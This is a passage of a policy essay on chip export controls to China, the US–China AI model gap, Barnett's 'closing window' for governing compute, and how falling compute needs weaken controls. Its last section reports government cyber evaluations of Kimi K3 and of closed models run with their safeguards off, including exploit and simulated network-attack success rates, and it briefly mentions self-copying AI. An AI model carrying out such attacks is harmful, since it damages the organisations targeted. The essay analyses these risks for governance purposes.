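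The best evidence for the objection is how quickly Chinese buyers have switched to domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* also reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects those two companies to dominate chip sales for AI servers. In November, Nvidia told investors that it was assuming no data centre computing revenue from China in the fourth quarter, according to Chen (2026) in *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*.

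Epoch AI describes how this switch could reinforce itself. Chinese laboratories that have to use Ascend chips find faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and the next laboratory has less trouble. Nvidia built much of its software advantage this way. Huawei's software is still far behind. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

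Other evidence for the objection is weaker. In *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, another Global Times article, Zhang (2026) credits American controls with accelerating self-sufficiency and cites a 613% rise in CXMT's revenue in a year. But CXMT's chief executive attributed the increase to more production and to higher prices during a memory shortage. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally* reports that shares in Chinese chip suppliers surged in late November as the controls tightened, but share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

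Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Huawei released its AI chip software in 2018. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the performance of Chinese chips has grown exponentially since 2017. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but Nvidia's B200 was three times as fast as Huawei's 910C.

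These dates are less decisive than they look, because Chinese companies had reason to fear dependence before the AI chip controls began. The United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018 and restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. The 910C is also a poor example of self-sufficiency, because a teardown showed that it contained processors made by TSMC and South Korean memory. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company in 2024.

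The January 2026 decision to allow H200 sales is a better test. If the controls were the main reason for China's push to make its own chips, relaxing them should have weakened it. Tang and Tran saw no sign of this a month later. The Chinese government was reportedly approving imports selectively, sometimes on condition that buyers also bought a minimum share of domestic chips. But after three years of controls, Chinese officials already knew that Washington could cut off the supply, which gave them a reason to continue the push even when sales were allowed again.

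The two sides are partly talking about different controls. Blocking sales of finished chips to China gives Huawei customers, but controls on EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit what Huawei can make for them. While memory is the bottleneck, Huawei can't make many more chips to meet the extra demand. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory costs rose.

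The extra revenue could still pay for research and new factories, so the objection may be stronger in the 2030s than it is now. Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that export controls have had limited success in stopping technology from spreading in the long run.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Chinese companies have roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet their models are only months behind American ones. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, American companies have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

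Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded instead that the gap had "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), the Stanford report found that the two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026. Epoch AI and Stanford disagree about whether a Chinese model has ever led, presumably because they chose different tests.

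They may disagree less about the size of the gap, because a small difference in score can take months to close. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on its index since January 2026. That is about 5% of the score of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, but it equals four months of progress. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the recent gap between the two countries is probably also about four months, near the bottom of the historical range.

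The strongest evidence that China is catching up is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviews 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so these results may overstate K3's abilities.

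It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the controls. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, which is good evidence that the shortage is holding it back. But American cloud companies also invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire thinks this is mainly because the Chinese companies can't get the chips.

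### Barnett's closing window

Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more concerned with whether governments could still stop everyone than with who leads. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) starts from an international agreement drafted by his colleagues that would limit training and monitor data centres. He lists fifteen developments that could make such an agreement unworkable and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

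| Reversible? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Yes | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; governments won't punish violations |
| With difficulty | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power between states changes |
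| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a much more efficient kind of AI appears; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases an AI that can run and copy itself without human help |

These are Barnett's judgements rather than measurements, but most are reasonable. A state that refuses inspectors can admit them later, and governments could in principle recover chips they had lost track of, but they can't undo the spread of a better algorithm.

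Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help substantially to build another model that could, or do either after somebody modifies it. He wants to prevent anyone from training such a model, because restricting its use would be much harder. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Inspectors looking for forbidden use would therefore have to check even people with a dozen chips, whom they could ignore if they were looking only for forbidden training.

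Barnett says the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen could hold such a model. That is fewer than the sixteen the draft agreement would let anyone keep without monitoring.

Deleting a dangerous model wouldn't solve the problem either. Training puts copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save more copies during training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government that had deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it to its rivals.

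Chips still matter after training because they limit how much anyone can do with a model. A group with thirteen chips can run one copy, perhaps slowly, while a company that wants thousands of AI researchers running at once needs a large data centre. Barnett accepts that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs for a very long time on a lot of hardware, it may be feasible to run it that way only on clusters that inspectors already monitor.

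Distributed training would weaken the limits on cluster size. Barnett suggests lowering the size at which monitoring begins, capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Some members of Tang and Tran's working group estimated that if developers can split a job among ten clusters, the monitoring threshold for cloud providers may have to fall by a factor of ten. Providers would then have to watch more lawful researchers and start-ups.

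Barnett recommends that governments act early, since nobody can tell in advance when they will pass a point of no return. He wants them to track existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, and encourage small users to rent chips instead of buying them. The weakness of this argument is that it applies equally well at any date, so it depends heavily on his claim that the measures impose relatively little burden. That may well be true of tracking chips. It would not be true of restricting AI research, which Barnett doesn't yet recommend but thinks would be necessary for any pause longer than a few months.

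Barnett's advice also fits awkwardly with the current controls on China. If they lead China to build its own complete chip supply chain, chip production will become less concentrated, and tracking new chips will require Beijing's cooperation. Barnett would try to prevent this by continuing to restrict chipmaking equipment.

### How fast the number of chips could fall

Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the yearly factor is *g*, a capability that takes *N* chips today will take *N*/*g*^*t* chips in *t* years. The table uses *N* = 100,000 and adds a middle case of *g* = 10.

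| | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| After 1 year | 33,000 | 10,000 | 1,700 |
| After 2 years | 11,000 | 1,000 | 28 |
| After 3 years | 3,700 | 100 | Less than 1 |

At the 2025 price of an H100, 11,000 chips would cost about $350 million and 28 would cost less than $1 million. So at the low end of the range, the capability would still be too expensive in two years for anyone but rich companies and states, while at the high end a university department could afford it.

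This calculation assumes that training takes the same time on the same kind of chip. A patient developer could use a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, and faster chips would reduce the number further. But progress may slow, and companies that keep their methods secret make it harder for others to benefit. The high estimate may also be wrong, and after two years the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 400.

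The same arithmetic shows how long a chip control can delay a company. If a capability needs *N* chips and the control limits the company to *n*, better algorithms take log(*N*/*n*)/log *g* years to make up the difference. Limiting the company to 10,000 chips instead of 100,000 delays it by about two years at the low end of the range for *g* and less than seven months at the high end. Limiting it to 1,000 chips only doubles the delay.

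### Behind the frontier or below a danger level?

A chip control could aim to keep a rival some distance behind the leader, however far the leader has got, or to keep the rival below a fixed level of dangerous capability. A rival that stays the same distance behind will still reach that level if the leader keeps advancing.

Chip controls can probably keep China behind the frontier for years. Suppose that American developers always have ten times as much training compute as Chinese developers, and that both have the same algorithms. McGuire says that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. Combined with Barnett's range for algorithms, this moves the frontier forward by a factor of 12.6 to 252 a year. Chinese developers would then be about 5 months behind at the fastest rate (log 10/log 252 years) and about 11 months behind at the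 slowest (log 10/log 12.6 years).

Epoch AI's average of seven months falls within this range. The match may be partly luck, because the calculation leaves out talent, distillation and secrecy. But it explains how a tenfold shortage of compute could produce such a short delay. It also suggests that much tighter controls would have a limited effect, since even a hundredfold shortage would leave the Chinese developers only 10 to 22 months behind.

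The lead should last as long as the shortage does, which is until at least 2030 according to Epoch AI's projections. American policy could end the lead sooner. McGuire calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power that year than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Keeping China below a fixed level of capability is much harder. If a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100s to train, Huawei's output for 2026 is nearly nine times that, though developers would need to get Huawei's software to work at that scale. Controls might delay China by months, or perhaps a year or two for a capability that needs far more chips, but better algorithms and growing production both weaken the controls.

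For a small group, the delay may last only until somebody publishes the weights of a model with the dangerous capability. That happens about four months after the first closed model reaches the same level, according to Epoch AI's recent average. The group then needs only enough chips to run the model, not to train it. Preventing this with chip controls alone would mean monitoring ever smaller purchases. Even just to prevent small groups from training such models themselves, a limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall to a single chip within two and a half years at Barnett's lowest rate of progress, or about eight months at the highest.

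Kimi K3 is behind the frontier but still dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests that British and American government institutes ran in July 2026. On 41 tasks involving flaws in a browser engine, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20. But it completed a full simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one attempt out of ten. The strongest closed models, which the testers ran with their safeguards off, succeeded in six or seven.

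One success in ten is a rough estimate, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the early failures and block later attempts. Still, chip controls can't recall a model like K3 once its weights are public.

The value of a few months' lead depends on what defenders can do with it. If software companies get a stronger model before attackers do, they can use it to find and fix weaknesses. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, so even in computer security the lead may be too short. If a model could help someone make a pathogen with no existing vaccine, a few months would help only if researchers could develop a vaccine in that time.
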